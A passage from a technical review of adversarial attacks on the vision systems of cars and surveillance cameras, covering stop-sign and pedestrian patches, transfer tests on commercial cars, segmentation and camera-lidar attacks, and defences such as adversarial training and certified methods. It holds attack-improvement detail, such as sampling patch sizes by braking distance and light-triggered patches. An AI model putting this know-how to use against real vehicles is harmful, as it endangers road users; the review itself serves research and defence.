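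The duty covers only some cameras. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A detector that only reports that a person is present doesn't identify anyone, so it would be covered only if it fell under another entry, such as safety components in road traffic management. Under the original Act, these duties would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

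## What an attack on a car's perception would have to achieve

An intruder in adversarial clothing has to fool a surveillance detector in nearly every frame, but an attack on a car only has to cause errors along the stretch of road where the car must notice a stop sign or a pedestrian in time to brake. The errors there must last long enough to get past software that smooths over a detector's mistakes.

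### From a missed box to a missed stop

In a typical camera-based driving system, a tracker links the detector's boxes from frame to frame, a planner decides how the car should move, and a controller works the brakes and steering. The tracker usually filters out isolated errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe trackers that start following an object only after several detections in a row and drop it only after several misses in a row. In Baidu's Apollo driving software, the thresholds are four detections and six misses.

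Suppose a patch hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, and the frames are independent. The chance that it hides the sign throughout any given run of six frames is then about 5%. If the patch works in 90% of frames, the chance is 53%. One research tracker drops an object only after 40 consecutive misses, and even the stronger patch has just a 1.5% chance of hiding the sign throughout any given run of that length. At 35 mph (56 km/h) and 20 frames per second, a car travels less than 5 metres in 6 frames and 31 metres in 40.

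Once the tracker has dropped the sign, the detector must find it in four frames in a row before the car starts tracking it again. This helps the attacker, because a detector that still finds the sign in one frame out of ten will almost never do that. The same rule makes it harder to get the car to track a phantom object.

The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. Hard braking at 6 m/s² stops a car from 35 mph in about 20 metres, and gentler braking at 3.4 m/s² takes about 36. To make the car cross a stop line, the attacker has to keep the sign untracked until the car is closer than this. After that, it is too late for a correct detection to help.

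Gentle braking makes the attack easier because the car must start braking farther from the sign, and patches hide a sign best at a distance, where it covers few pixels in the camera image. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, one patch never made a hard-braking car cross the stop line. When the car braked gently, the same patch succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with another driving system's settings.

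### What the stop-sign experiments measured

In RP2, the best-known attack on road signs, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) made a network misread a sign by covering part of it with stickers that resembled graffiti. Another version hid stop signs from the detector YOLOv2 in about 63.5% of outdoor frames, at distances of up to 30 feet (9 metres). But a car at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop even with hard braking, so this result is little evidence of whether a car would have stopped.

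Wang and colleagues tested how RP2 and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), affect the car. They filmed full-size printed signs beside a road from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often the detectors found the signs at each distance. They then used these rates in a driving simulator, where a virtual car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard brake controller approached a stop line at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

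The strongest attack, RP2 on YOLOv2, hid its sign in 71% of frames on average. None of the attacks made the car cross the line at speeds where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign.

The patch accounts for only about 5 points of that 71%, because YOLOv2 also missed ordinary stop signs about 66% of the time. Both figures are averages over nine distance bands, and the detector found no ordinary signs beyond 20 metres.

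The SIB attack on YOLOv3 was weak at the distance that mattered for braking. The car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames. The car was always tracking the sign before it had to brake.

Wang and colleagues trace part of this weakness to how attackers compute the patches. Earlier methods showed the detector signs of many sizes, all equally often. On a real road, a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed $v$ and frame rate $\eta$, the number of frames per pixel of width is

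$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

where $F$ counts the frames so far. The sign grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly at the end, so the camera records four times as many frames per pixel of width at 40 pixels as at 80.

The paper's method, SysAdv, samples sizes in these proportions and uses only distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find an ordinary sign. Either change alone raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, and both together raised it by about 70. The table gives this share, as a percentage of ten runs, for patches computed on the detector in the car.

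| Attack and detector | Speed | Original patch | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0 | 80 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0 | 100 |

Slower cars were harder to attack. They can brake later, so the patch has to keep working at close range, where it is weakest. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also required an extra penalty to make the pattern smoother.

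The original stop-sign patches failed because they worked at the wrong distances, and an attacker with full access to the detector could largely correct this. Even the original patches may work somewhat better on a real road than in the simulator, because real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, while the simulator dropped detections independently in each frame.

Attacks that hide pedestrians needed less improvement. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average with patterns made by the 2019 T-shirt method of Xu and colleagues, and in 82% with SysAdv. At 35 mph, even the original method caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector. Wang and colleagues report no collision rates for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused. The missing baseline matters most for YOLOv2, which had trouble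 detecting even ordinary signs in time.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also moves from single detectors to complete driving agents, using patches in the CARLA simulator.

### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers keep their perception software secret, so an attacker would usually have to rely on transfer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks on four recent cars from large brands. They computed the patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove the cars past the signs on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not show the driver the sign.

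Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. In 28 of them, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, which involved the same car, the attack hid the stop sign in all three runs.

Results on research models poorly predicted which attacks would work on cars. The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

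*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. The later tests make it unlikely that this result holds for cars in general.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. They showed a stationary car a sign for one second, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The car kept the sign and its location in memory until it passed that spot.

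This memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and one detection is enough for it to remember the sign. A patch that has a 90% chance of hiding a real sign each time has only a 35% chance of hiding it all ten times. If the car has just a 10% chance of detecting a fake sign each time, there is a 65% chance that it will detect the sign at least once. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to earlier white-box attacks, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

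Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on commercial cars. Their results give this limited support, since the only car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had one. Differences between the cars' models and the surrogates probably mattered more.

The tests may also make the cars look safer than they are. The testers drove at 5 mph for safety, so the last 50 metres took 22 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, and the patches had to work for much longer than on an ordinary road. The tests covered only attacks that hide signs, and they left out SysAdv because its patches had not yet been shown to transfer.

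Fake signs may therefore be the more promising attack on cars with memory. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wear T-shirts with patches meant to make a simulated car detect stop signs. A car that acted on such a detection could brake in the middle of traffic.

### Printed patches against road segmentation

A car's planner can use a segmentation network to identify which parts of the scene are road, so an attacker might try to corrupt the network's output with a poster or billboard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, tests this kind of attack in three increasingly realistic settings. The targets are ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, which are fast enough for use in a moving car, and the slower PSPNet.

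"Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving against Real-World Adversarial Patch ..." tests patches pasted into Cityscapes photographs, then patches on virtual billboards in CARLA, and finally a printed patch. The attack's loss gradually shifts its weight from correctly classified pixels to misclassified ones, much as SegPGD's does. It ignores the pixels under the patch, so covering part of the scene doesn't count as success.

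The table shows mIoU with patches of random colours and with adversarial ones. On Cityscapes, the patch covers about 9% of the image. The "fixed" patch stays in the same place during optimisation, while the "robust" patch varies in position, size and noise. The CARLA figures are averages over three billboards, with patches computed for the exact geometry of each scene.

| Network | Cityscapes, random | Cityscapes, fixed | Cityscapes, robust | CARLA, random | CARLA, adversarial |
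|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 60 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 56 |
| BiSeNet | 54 | 5 | 19 | 50 | 45 |
| DDRNet | 65 | 9 | 45 | 59 | 51 |
| PSPNet | 67 | 0 | 1 | – | – |

The fixed patches did the most damage in photographs but had almost no effect when placed on the CARLA billboards. Even the patches computed for each billboard lowered mIoU by only about 6 points on average, although the billboards measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres.

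The printed poster was much smaller, at 1 by 2 metres. Outdoors, it changed a considerable area of ICNet's output but left distant parts of the image intact, and its effect weakened with distance. Nesti and colleagues support this with example images but give no scores for the main outdoor test. They conclude that the practical relevance of these attacks is doubtful.

The damage stays near the patch largely because a convolution combines only neighbouring values, so the patch's influence spreads outwards only layer by layer. Distant pixels still receive plenty of correct evidence from their own surroundings. Real-time networks also commonly have a separate branch that preserves spatial detail.

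PSPNet averages features over large parts of the image and uses these averages when it labels each pixel, so a patch can affect distant pixels more directly. This may be why PSPNet failed almost completely, although the networks differ in other ways too. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) describes IPatch, an attack designed to change labels far from the patch.

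Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that two patches often do more damage than one of the same total area. On Cityscapes, splitting the largest patch in two lowered ICNet's mIoU from 43% to 21% and DDRNet's from 53% to 35%, but made little difference to BiSeNet. An attacker could therefore do more damage using several billboards on a street than using a single large one.

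Universal patches were poor at removing pedestrians. The IoU for pedestrians fell only from 89% to 88% on DDRNet and from 85% to 70% on BiSeNet. The universal perturbation of Metzen and colleagues had done far better against an older network, but it could change every pixel in the image, including those on the pedestrians.

Getting road mislabelled as pavement was easier on some networks than on others. The IoU for road fell from 98% to 12% on DDRNet and to 37% on BiSeNet, but only to 94% on ICNet. Rossolini and colleagues didn't connect the networks to a planner, so it is unclear whether a car would stop, swerve or rely on its map.

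### OmniPatch: one patch for several architectures

*OmniPatch* (March 2026) addresses transfer between segmentation models. An earlier patch, from *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), reduced the mIoU of its surrogate, PIDNet-S, from 87.0% to 77.9%, but did no more damage to PIDNet-M, a larger version, than a random patch did.

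OmniPatch first computes its patch on SegFormer, a transformer, and then on SegFormer and the convolutional PIDNet-S together. In the second stage, a loss term rewards changes that push both networks in the same direction:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\cos(g_{\text{T}}, g_{\text{C}})$$

where $g_{\text{T}}$ and $g_{\text{C}}$ are the gradients from the transformer and the convolutional network. If they point in opposite directions, a step that harms one network helps the other, and the loss is at its highest.

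The patch covers 1.9% of the image. It reduced PIDNet-S to 73.0%, and it transferred to PIDNet-M, which fell from 86.8% to 73.9%. BiSeNetV1, a different design, fell from 71.5% to 64.1%.

*OmniPatch* assumes that transformers are easier to disrupt with patches, but the score of SegFormer, a transformer, fell the least of the six networks tested, from 74.3% to 67.8%. SegFormer ran on smaller images than the others, which may have affected this result. The networks not used to compute the patch were all convolutional, so the test doesn't show that the patch transfers to a new transformer.

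The test also let the attacker choose a new position for the patch in each photograph, which is unrealistic because a printed patch can't move from frame to frame. The method used SegFormer's output to find an uncertain area near a pole and put the patch there. The errors again centred on the patch. *OmniPatch* reports no physical test.

### Objects designed to fool both cameras and lidar

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar offers little protection against an altered stop sign, because it can detect the panel but generally can't read it. But it can detect a pedestrian as a solid object, so a printed shirt that fools the camera may not fool a system that combines both sensors.

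*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the object's shape as well as its appearance. A language model edits a text description of a pedestrian, for example by adding a bag or changing the clothes, and other models turn the description into a three-dimensional figure. Software inserts the figure into recorded camera images and simulates the laser points it would reflect. The attack keeps edits that lower a combined loss, which includes the confidence of the camera detector YOLOv10x and the camera-lidar detector MambaFusion. It needs only the detectors' final boxes and scores, not their weights.

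The tests used 50 moments from ten scenes in nuScenes, a driving dataset with camera and lidar recordings. The table shows how often each detector missed the figure, as a percentage.

| Figure | Camera detector | Camera-lidar detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Random edits | 14 | 35 | 14 |
| Optimised against camera only | 78 | 23 | 20 |
| Optimised against camera-lidar only | 15 | 87 | 14 |
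| Optimised against both | 68 | 96 | 64 |

Optimising against the camera detector alone barely affected the combined detector, so lidar helped against that attack, but it didn't help against an attack designed for both detectors. The figures also fooled detectors not used in the optimisation. Both detectors missed them 54% of the time when the camera detector was replaced, and 66% when the combined detector was replaced. On KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with different sensors, both missed them 58.9% of the time.

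No one has built these figures or put them in front of a real lidar. The combined detector also missed 20% of the ordinary generated pedestrians, so some failures may come from how the software creates and inserts pedestrians. The attack computed a new figure for each of the 50 moments, using up to 800 queries, so it didn't produce one object that works everywhere.

Li and colleagues placed the figures 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car, because lidar returns from farther away are too sparse for reliable detection even without an attack. But a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. To cause a collision at that speed, the detector would also have to miss the figure from farther away. The tests did not cover those distances or include a tracker.

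### Patches that wait for a trigger

An ordinary patch on a stop sign affects every vulnerable car that passes, so someone is more likely to notice the problem. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, designed patches that leave the sign readable until the attacker shines coloured light on them or puts a traffic cone nearby. They optimise each patch under several conditions at once, with a different desired output for each condition.

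When light triggered the attack, a test counted as a success only if the detector read the sign correctly without the light, missed it under one colour and misread it under another. The attack succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on digital images, depending on the detector, and 37% to 49% of the time with a printed patch and a cheap torch. Just hiding the sign is easier, and this worked at least 96% of the time with a stationary camera. From a small vehicle moving at 18 km/h, it worked 78% to 87% of the time at distances of 9 to 15 metres.

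The cone was less practical. With YOLOv5, the attack hid the sign 95.5% of the time when the cone was within 5 cm of it, but only 51.5% of the time at 15 to 20 cm, and it had almost no effect beyond 30 cm. The success rate also fell to about 50% when the camera was 8 to 10 metres away, roughly where a car travelling at 25 mph would have to start braking.

In the light attack, the torch stood 2.3 metres in front of the sign, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is weaker in daylight. An attacker who wants to choose a victim therefore needs to have equipment beside the road at the right moment.

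### How much is at stake

The strongest reason for concern is that one patch could affect many cars. An attacker can put a patch on a public sign without access to any car, and cars that run the same software are likely to share its weaknesses. The one commercial car that missed the attacked stop signs did so in all six runs with the two successful patches, so other cars of that model would probably miss them too. In 2023, at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offered cameras that read road signs.

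Wang and colleagues estimate that their commercial tests represent at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States that year. This is probably too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, while the tests covered one model from each of four, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

The danger of a missed sign depends on whether a person or the car is driving. In the commercial tests, the car failed to display a stop sign that a person at the wheel could still read. A self-driving car may act on the error before anyone can correct it, and a driverless taxi may have nobody to correct it at all. The simulated cars that crossed the stop line had no human driver, but the attacker had full access to their detectors.

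An attacker who can put a patch on a stop sign can more simply cover or remove the sign, which requires no knowledge of any model and also affects human drivers. The main advantage of a patch is that people can still read the sign, so the danger to automated cars may go unnoticed for longer.

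## Defences and what they leave open

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. It can keep a segmentation model useful under small perturbations, but it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Other defences look for signs of an attack in a model's output, or prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change that output.

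### Adversarial training for segmentation

Song and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the loss on training image $x_i$ under the worst perturbation $\delta_i$, and PGD or a similar attack approximates it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on both the clean and the attacked images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. If the attack takes $k$ steps, training requires about $k+1$ times as much computation as usual.

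*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020) introduced DDCAT, an early form of adversarial training for segmentation. During training, one branch of the network learns to divide the pixels between a main branch and an auxiliary branch. The finished model keeps only the main branch, so it runs no slower than an ordinary one.

The SEA attack had already reduced a DDCAT-trained model's performance to almost nothing with perturbations of 2/255. Matyasko and colleagues found that DDCAT training gave some benefit against smaller perturbations. On VOC at 0.25/255, their attack TsallisPGD left a DDCAT-trained PSPNet with 33.2% mIoU and a normally trained one with 12.9%. At 1/255, the smallest change that can be stored in an 8-bit image, the scores were 1.1% and 0.1%.

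Croce and colleagues got much better results by changing the starting point. A segmentation model normally starts from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, which even tiny perturbations can fool. Their method, PIR-AT, starts from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and then trains the whole segmentation model against PGD attacks at 4/255.

The table shows mIoU on VOC under SEA for a UPerNet with a small ConvNeXt backbone. The cost column is calculated from the $k+1$ rule, in units of 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training.

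| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative cost | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

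Training with an ordinary backbone took six times as long as with a robust one to reach about the same robustness. This comparison does not count the training of the robust classifier itself, but such classifiers are free to download.

The same model scored 77.2% without adversarial training, so PIR-AT with five steps lowered its clean mIoU by 2 points. The drop is probably larger on ADE20K, which has many more classes. On that dataset, a model with almost no robustness scored 36.4% on clean images and the PIR-AT model scored 31.7%.

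The next table shows the mIoU that PIR-AT models keep under TsallisPGD, the strongest single attack in the 2026 comparison, and under combinations of attacks. "Several $q$" is the worst result from several versions of the TsallisPGD loss, each with a fixed $q$.

| Model | Attack | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, UPerNet | TsallisPGD | 75.2 | 64.7 | 39.0 | 9.7 |
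| VOC, UPerNet | Several $q$ | 75.2 | 64.4 | 36.3 | 7.3 |
| VOC, UPerNet | SEA | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-50 | SEA | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | TsallisPGD | 31.8 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | SEA | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

The VOC UPerNet keeps about 86% of its score at the perturbation budget used in training, about half at twice that budget, and almost nothing at three times. The PSPNet does much worse at 8/255, so the training recipe alone doesn't determine how robust a model is.

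EroSeg-AT, from January 2026, changes the attack used in training to EroSeg, which starts with the correctly labelled pixels that the model is least sure of. The table compares it with other seven-step training attacks on a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone. RP-PGD is a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and boundaries. "Attacked" is the mIoU after 20 steps of plain PGD at 8/255.

| Training attack | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
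|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 5.5 | 60.1 | 1.5 |
| PGD | 65.8 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 21.9 |
| SegPGD | 67.9 | 24.6 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| RP-PGD | 69.3 | 26.0 | 50.5 | 24.6 |
| EroSeg | 71.5 | 26.6 | 50.9 | 25.4 |

On VOC, EroSeg-AT mainly improves clean accuracy, beating PGD training by almost 6 points. Its lead under attack is only 1.5 points, and that test was weak. Going from 10 to 20 PGD steps lowered the EroSeg-AT model's score from 39.9% to 26.6%, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. Song and colleagues didn't test the model against SEA or TsallisPGD, and its scores can't be compared with those of PIR-AT.

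### Adversarial training for detectors

Robust pretraining seems to matter just as much for detectors. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that earlier defences gave "a false sense of security" and that adversarially pretrained backbones were essential. With such a backbone and brief adversarial training, unmodified detectors were much more robust than those from earlier work.

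*PBCAT* (2025) extends this recipe to adversarial patches, using about as much compute as standard adversarial training. Its detector starts from a robust ResNet-50 and trains on COCO for 48 epochs. But current YOLO models have custom backbones, and nobody has released robust versions of these, so a developer who wanted to train a YOLO model this way would first have to repeat the pretraining on ImageNet. This gap matters because many of the patches and clothing patterns designed to evade surveillance target YOLO models.

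Another defence, RobustDet, adds a small network that estimates whether an image has been attacked. The detector uses this estimate to blend several sets of weights in each convolutional layer. Chen and colleagues applied this method to a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. The table gives mAP on street scenes.

| Detector | Clean | Clean, large objects | Attacked | Attacked, small objects | Attacked, large objects |
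|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 54.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| RobustDet | 19.8 | 36.7 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.9 |

The defence reduced the detector's clean mAP by a third, and the detector was still nearly useless under attack. Chen and colleagues think better training settings could improve both scores. The budget was also twice the usual one.

Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. *LipSSD* (2026) points out that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, budget and loss. A detector trained against vanishing attacks, for example, might still report phantom objects.

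Training against patches is also difficult because a patch can go almost anywhere on an object. *IPG* (2025) considers it impractical to compute a new patch at every training step. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for aerial image detectors, avoids this computation by pasting random patches onto objects. It also masks out the background, using the bounding boxes already in the training data. The paper reports that the defence worked in physical tests and against attackers who knew about it.

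### Training against universal noise

Training against universal perturbations takes much less computation than ordinary adversarial training, which computes a new perturbation for each image and then discards it. A universal perturbation can stay in use throughout training, with one small update per batch of images. Chaubey and colleagues explain that this takes only one backward pass per training step, whereas PGD needs one for each of its iterations.

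Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, trained robust ImageNet classifiers this way with twice the computation of normal training. They also developed a version that updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time and needs almost no extra computation.

Standard adversarial training also protects against universal perturbations, because

$$\max_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_{\delta_i}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

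The left side is the worst average loss that one shared perturbation can cause, and the right side is the worst average loss with a separate perturbation for each image. Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations, A and B. A causes a loss of 4 on the first image and 1 on the second, while B causes 1 on the first and 4 on the second. Choosing the worse perturbation for each image gives an average loss of 4, but using either one on both images gives only 2.5. Standard adversarial training therefore prepares the model for a stronger attack than a universal one, and gives up accuracy on clean images for protection the model may not need.

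*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reduces this waste by using each perturbation on several training images, which brings the loss closer to the left side of the inequality. On high-resolution segmentation, models trained this way withstood universal perturbations better than standard adversarially trained models with the same clean accuracy. The method suits systems whose attackers can't compute a perturbation for each frame, but it protects less against attackers who can.

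### Checking whether outputs agree

A perturbation often affects two views of a scene differently, so a defender can look for attacks by comparing the labels predicted for each view. Xiao and colleagues segment pairs of overlapping crops, each 512 pixels wide and shifted by 32 to 64 pixels, and compute the mIoU between the two sets of labels in the overlap. If the average over several pairs is lower than that of every image in a clean set, the system reports an attack.

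Xiao and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. For an attack called Houdini, AUC was between 92% and 97% with one pair of crops and 100% with five pairs. They also tested an attacker who knew about the check and perturbed the image so that random crops, as well as the whole picture, produced the false labels. Detection still worked almost perfectly, which they attribute to the huge number of possible crops.

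In these tests, the attacker always tried to replace the whole scene, for example with a cartoon cat or a single colour. An attack that removed one pedestrian would leave most of the overlap unchanged and would probably be harder to detect. The check is also slow, because five pairs of crops require ten extra segmentations per image.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed comparing a detector with a model that outlines individual objects. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and enough overlap, for example an IoU above 50%. The consistency score works out as

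$$C=\frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}$$

where $M$ is the number of matches, and $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers of objects the two models report. If the detector reports ten objects, the segmenter eight, and seven match, the score is 0.78. A score below a chosen threshold counts as an attack.

When the attacker targeted only one model, AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best ones. The best pairs shared a type of backbone and a similar design, even though perturbations transferred easily between them. The perturbations made the two models detect different false objects.

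Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks on both models at once. The first attack raised the sum of the models' losses. The second also favoured perturbations that made the two models' candidate boxes similar. The table gives the results for a RetinaNet and a Mask R-CNN.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmenter mAP | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
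| Segmenter only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with matching errors | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack nearly disabled both models and made them agree much more often, but AUC was still 95%. These two models have different backbones. Chen and colleagues recommend pairs that share a backbone, which might be easier to push into the same error.

A more serious gap is that all these attacks tried to cause as many errors as possible. Suppose both models normally find the same ten objects, and an attacker hides one pedestrian from the detector alone. The score is then 18/19, or 0.95, above the average for clean images. If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both models, the score is a perfect 1. The check is more useful when few objects are in view. In a road test, a printed stop sign fooled the detector at 20 and 25 metres, but the segmenter still found the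 sign and the system logged an alert.

False alarms would also be a problem in a car. The check ran at 20 frames per second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce a false alarm every five seconds on average.

### Guarantees for segmentation

Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation of a given kind and size can change an output. For segmentation, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and segments them all. A pixel gets its most common label if the model chooses that label with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise the system abstains and leaves the pixel unlabelled.

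*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee. The labelled pixels keep their labels under any perturbation whose total size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is below a radius $R$. *Position* (2025) gives a general formula for the radius, based on the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ as these probabilities, it becomes

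$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\tau)\big)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With strong noise of 64 levels and a threshold of 0.75, $R$ is about 43 levels.

That radius covers a change of 43 levels to a single pixel value, but only about 0.03 levels per value if the change is spread evenly over a 1024-by-512 colour image. Changing every value in such an image by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 10,000 levels, more than 200 times the radius. The guarantee therefore covers almost none of the attacks at 8/255 that adversarial training is meant to withstand.

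The guarantee also relies on random samples, so it can be wrong. If the chance of error were 0.1% for each pixel, an image with half a million pixels would have about 500 false guarantees. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that applying smoothing naively to every pixel would take too many samples to make the guarantees reliable for the whole image. Abstaining on uncertain pixels makes the problem manageable, but it leaves gaps in the label map, and the system still has to run the network many times per image.

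Methods also provide different kinds of guarantees. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) warns that these guarantees must be carefully matched before they can be compared.

### Guarantees against patches

Patches can take any colour, so limiting the total size of a perturbation does not help against them. Certified patch defences instead limit the patch's area. PatchCleanser, designed for image classifiers, covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that, wherever a patch of a given size lies, at least one hides it completely. It certifies a clean image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

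The proof depends on how PatchCleanser chooses a label. If the predictions under single masks disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask in turn. It accepts the minority label only if the prediction never changes. A wrong label can't pass this test, because one of the added masks hides the patch, and the classifier then receives only a clean image with two masks on it. Certification takes a lot of computation, since 36 masks give 630 pairs for each image.

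Masks are a particular problem for traffic signs, whose meaning depends on a small symbol in the middle. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that the original PatchCleanser certified a correct answer for only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs. Training the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of masks, mostly near the centre, raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy under real adversarial patches rose from about 74% to between 80.9% and 85.7%. Accuracy is higher than the certified rate because a sign without a guarantee may still be classified correctly under the particular patch tested.

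These classifiers label a sign but don't have to find it in a street scene. For detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists ObjectSeeker, a certified defence from 2023 against patches that hide objects. Its guarantee doesn't cover patches that create phantom objects. Certified defences also depend on strict assumptions, including about the size and number of patches, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). The guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker uses a larger patch or more patches than assumed.

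### Attackers who know about the defence

Many defences look strong because their designers tested them only against attacks not designed to evade them. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple alternative to their crop check. The alternative blurs the image and reports an attack if the labels change too much. Against ordinary attacks, this blur check worked about as well as the crop check. They then put the blur in front of the network as an extra layer, so that the attacker's gradients accounted for it. In some tests AUC fell from 100% to 0%, meaning every attacked image looked less suspicious than every clean one.

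Defences meant to clean the image before segmenting it have rarely been tested against strong attacks. Croce and colleagues name two, one based on a denoising network and one on a classical noise filter, whose designers tried only attacks with limited budgets. Stronger attacks had already defeated similar defences for classifiers.

Testing a patch detector only on the patches it was trained on can lead to choosing the wrong design. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to recognise images containing a patch, using features from either VGG16 or a vision transformer. VGG16 features did better when training and test used the same patch, with accuracy of 97% or more, but transformer features did better on new patches, which a real attacker would probably use.

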